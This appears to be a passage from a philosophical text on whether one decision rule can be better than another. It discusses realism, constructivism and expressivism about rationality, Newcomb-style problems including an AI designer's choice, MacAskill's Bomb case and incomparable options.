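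A more serious problem for the realist is explaining how anyone could know such facts. Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection shaped our evaluative intuitions by favouring ancestors whose intuitions helped them have surviving children, whether or not those intuitions matched any independent truth about value. A match would therefore look like an extraordinary coincidence. Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to realism, knows of no reply that succeeds. He also sees a difficulty for the sceptic, because if there are no facts about what we should believe, it can't be true that we should believe there are none. Parfit made this point but admitted that it might not refute the sceptic.

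Street's own view, a form of constructivism, is that there are facts about reasons but they depend on each person's point of view. A person has a reason to do something if her judgment that she has one would survive scrutiny in the light of her other judgments about reasons. People can still be wrong about their reasons. Someone who cares most about a secure retirement may think it reasonable to put all her savings into one company, and be wrong by her own standards. The view also avoids the coincidence, because the facts depend on attitudes that evolution shaped. But two people who are each perfectly consistent may have different reasons. If one cares most about never passing up a certain $1,000 and the other about being the kind of person who ends up rich, each may be right about which boxes to take. Critics object that a consistent sadist would then have reason to be cruel, and Street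 accepts this consequence.

### Expressing norms instead of stating facts

Expressivists think that a call to use a rule mainly expresses an attitude rather than describing something. Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), held that calling something rational expresses one's acceptance of norms that permit it. Railton (1993), in *Noncognitivism about Rationality*, says such a view is tempting because we can watch what people do, enforce laws and look things up in rule books without ever seeming to come across a normative fact.

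Gibbard agrees with the realist that no list of criteria can define "rational". Eriksson (1995) explains that Gibbard rejects such definitions because they leave no room to ask whether something that meets the criteria really is rational. For Gibbard, however, that question is about which norms to accept. This fits the two advisers in Newcomb's problem well, since they agree about the facts and disagree about what to do, and neither needs to be overlooking anything.

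Simple versions of expressivism have trouble with logic. If "you should use R" amounts to a cheer for R, it is unclear what someone means who says that it is not true that you should use either R or S. Gibbard's solution is to combine possible facts with possible norms. In a small example, there are two possibilities about which rule earns more and two norms that a person might accept:

| | Norm: use the rule that earns more | Norm: use S, because it is the custom |
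|---|---|---|
| R earns more | Use R | Use S |
| S earns more | Use S | Use S |

Someone who thinks you should use R rules out every combination except the one at the top left, while someone who denies it rules out only that one. If someone who accepts the norm about earning learns that S earns more, she has to change her mind about R. The same logic applies to ordinary statements, although here part of what she accepts is a norm and not a fact.

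Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, objects that Gibbard's view splits many concepts in two. We use words like "reason" and "good" to explain things as well as to recommend them. Elsewhere, Railton gives the example of Bobby Shaftoe, who goes to sea to make his fortune. If he does better than other people with the same aims, we may explain this by saying he is more rational, perhaps because he estimates probabilities well. Here "rational" seems to describe him. Gibbard needs one concept for the explanation and another for the recommendation, but ordinary speakers don't appear to switch between them.

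Railton also doubts that Gibbard can draw the line between facts and values as a matter of fact. If a claim about what a word means is partly a claim about how people ought to use it, then Gibbard's claim about the meaning of "rational" is partly normative and so, by his own account, not purely factual. This is a problem for the theory's ambition more than for its treatment of comparisons. An expressivist could accept that she is partly recommending a way to understand the word. She could also answer the point about Shaftoe by describing him as good at achieving his aims and reserving "rational" for endorsement.

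Expressivists can still speak of facts. If "it is a fact that she should use R" means no more than "she should use R", anyone who accepts the second can assert the first. Expressivists can also admit that they might be wrong, meaning that they might give up the norm if they knew more or thought more clearly. But they can't use the fact that she should use R to explain why people came to accept that she should, as Lonnie's dehydration explains why he came to like 7-Up. Claims about yield are as factual for expressivists as for anyone else, since those claims don't express acceptance of any norm.

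### The right standard and the right algorithm

Part of the dispute over decision theories comes from using a name like "CDT" for both a criterion of rightness and a procedure that always produces the acts that meet it. Garfinkel thinks that switching between these meanings has confused many readers, because the criterion is a normative claim, and only a procedure can perform well or badly, given some definition of performance.

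He gives the example of an AI system that will face many Newcomb problems and cannot modify itself. A designer who accepts CDT as her criterion should, by that criterion, give the system a procedure that takes only one box, because she acts before the predictions are made, like the woman choosing a rule on Thursday.

People who debate AI safety online have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some think that designers can ignore the academic dispute, because the rival criteria mostly lead to the same designs. Others argue that the standard for a good decision should be the same for brains and machines, just as arithmetic is the same for people and calculators. They object to CDT because its own followers would build something that disobeys it. The first group replies that the same is true of act utilitarianism, which few philosophers consider refuted for that reason, and that the alternatives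 to CDT have a worse defect.

William MacAskill's "Bomb" example shows what they have in mind. A person must take one of two boxes. The box on the right costs $100 to take. The box on the left is free, but a predictor put a bomb in it if he expected her to take the one on the right. He is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she knows that the bomb is there. People whose rule is to take the left box almost always save $100, so the rule is worth having unless avoiding the explosion is worth more than

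$100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶.

Yet a person who follows the rule now will burn to death to save $100. Supporters and opponents of the rule agree on the arithmetic. Supporters say that she has lost a bet at excellent odds, while opponents think that a criterion of rightness should never recommend an act that is certain to make things worse.

Garfinkel thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance that normative decision theory will help prevent large-scale accidents with AI. He argues that followers of CDT and EDT do not disagree about how a given system will behave, so settling their dispute would not help a designer identify dangerous systems. He is more hopeful about research that compares algorithms on a stated measure, though its results will depend on which alternatives the researchers think of.

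A more radical view is that there is no fact about which decision theory is better. Its defenders point out that "better" could be judged by what an agent would earn if a miracle changed her choice at the last moment, by which actual agents end up rich, or by which theory programmers should build in, and that these standards give different answers. They also describe someone falling from the Empire State Building who follows "Floating Decision Theory", which recommends floating gently to the ground. Floating would be best, but he can't do it. They think that choosing contrary to a perfect prediction is similar, so our usual sense of a better choice is no guide.

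Critics reply that a theory should be judged by how it handles the options people have, and that floating would be an excellent choice for someone wearing flying boots. They also point out that a field can lack one true theory and still have better and worse ones. Computer scientists can prove that some models of computation do everything others can and more, without asking which model is the true one. A comment on Garfinkel's post compares "should" to "north". A compass and the Earth's axis give nearly the same direction in most places, different directions in Greenland and none in space. Travellers can still use the word if they say which north they mean where the two differ.

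The sceptics are right that "better" must be fully specified before anyone can test it, but they go too far in suggesting that this leaves nothing to debate. Axelrod had specified his tournament completely, and Knight and colleagues still needed 25,000 runs to find out how often TIT FOR TAT would win it.

### Unknown, relative and undecided

One rule can be better than another without anyone knowing it. TIT FOR TWO TATS would have won Axelrod's first tournament, and this was true before anyone worked it out. Other facts of this kind may never be known. Levitt could estimate the average effect of a major change on people whose choice the coin swayed, but no experiment can show whether a particular woman who kept her job would have been happier if she had left.

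Facts can be relative without being matters of opinion. Another comment on Garfinkel's post gives the example of the acceleration due to gravity, which differs from planet to planet. A stone falls more slowly on the Moon than on the Earth, whatever anyone thinks. Similarly, the best stake on Kelly's coin depends on what the bettor wants, and the question of which stake is best has no answer unless we specify that. Baron accepts a similar limit, that we cannot compare two whole sets of goals unless they share a core of goals. Darmstadter's travellers, who had different tastes in motels, faced the same difficulty.

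A person's goals can also change over time, and a rule may change them. Baron once considered running for Congress, expecting to lose but hoping to educate voters. He foresaw that he would start wanting to win as the race went on. The campaign might then have succeeded by his original goals but failed by his later ones. He decided not to run, based on the goals he had when he made the decision, which included not acquiring goals he couldn't achieve. A comparison of rules that change people should specify when they held the goals it uses.

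Sometimes there may be no fact at all about which of two rules is better, even for one group with one set of goals. In the earlier example of colleagues choosing a restaurant, letting one person decide scored 7 for the meal and 1 for having a say, while voting scored 6 and 4. Suppose the colleagues' values are not precise enough to fix the exchange rate k, the enjoyment that one unit of having a say is worth, and settle only that it is between 0.2 and 0.6. The table shows what happens if the person who chooses gets better at finding restaurants:

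| Enjoyment when one person chooses | Voting is better if k is above | Result for k between 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.33 | Neither is definitely better |
| 7.1 | 0.37 | Neither is definitely better |
| 8.0 | 0.67 | One person choosing is better |

The two methods in the top row are not equally good. If they were, slightly improving one would make it better than the other, and the second row shows that it doesn't. Philosophers call such options incomparable, or say that they are on a par. A third method that scored 6 for the meal and 1 for having a say would still be worse than both at any exchange rate in the range. Some philosophers would say instead that k has an exact value that the colleagues don't know. The two views are hard to tell apart in practice, but they affect the reasons for collecting more data, which could reveal an exact exchange rate only if there is one. Railton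 leaves open whether every moral judgment is either true or false, and a tester can do the same for comparisons of rules.

### What would show the claim to be false

Anyone who claims that one rule is better than another can be asked what finding would show that it isn't. "Finding" should include a proof or a counterexample as well as an observation, since no trial could refute a theorem about Kelly's rule. The answer depends on which claim the person is making:

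| Claim | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| Buying requests yields more hours of reading at these branches next year than buying prize-winners | A fair trial in which prize-winners yield at least as many |
| Drinking what he craves is better for Lonnie than drinking clear liquids | Evidence that he would reject the rule if he knew what it does to him |
| She ought to take both boxes, whatever the average winnings | No result about money |

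The bottom row does not make the claim meaningless. A constructivist would look for a conflict between the claim and the woman's other judgments about reasons. A realist would look for an argument that the claim is false, and an expressivist would look for considerations that would lead its supporters to accept different norms. But its supporters should not cite winnings as evidence for it if they would still hold it when winnings favored the other procedure.

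It is best to decide which fact would make one procedure better before running the test, as with the choice of a goal. If buying prize-winning books leads to more hours of reading, and a supporter of buying requested books then objects that reading was never the point, she may have a good reason, but she is now defending a different claim.
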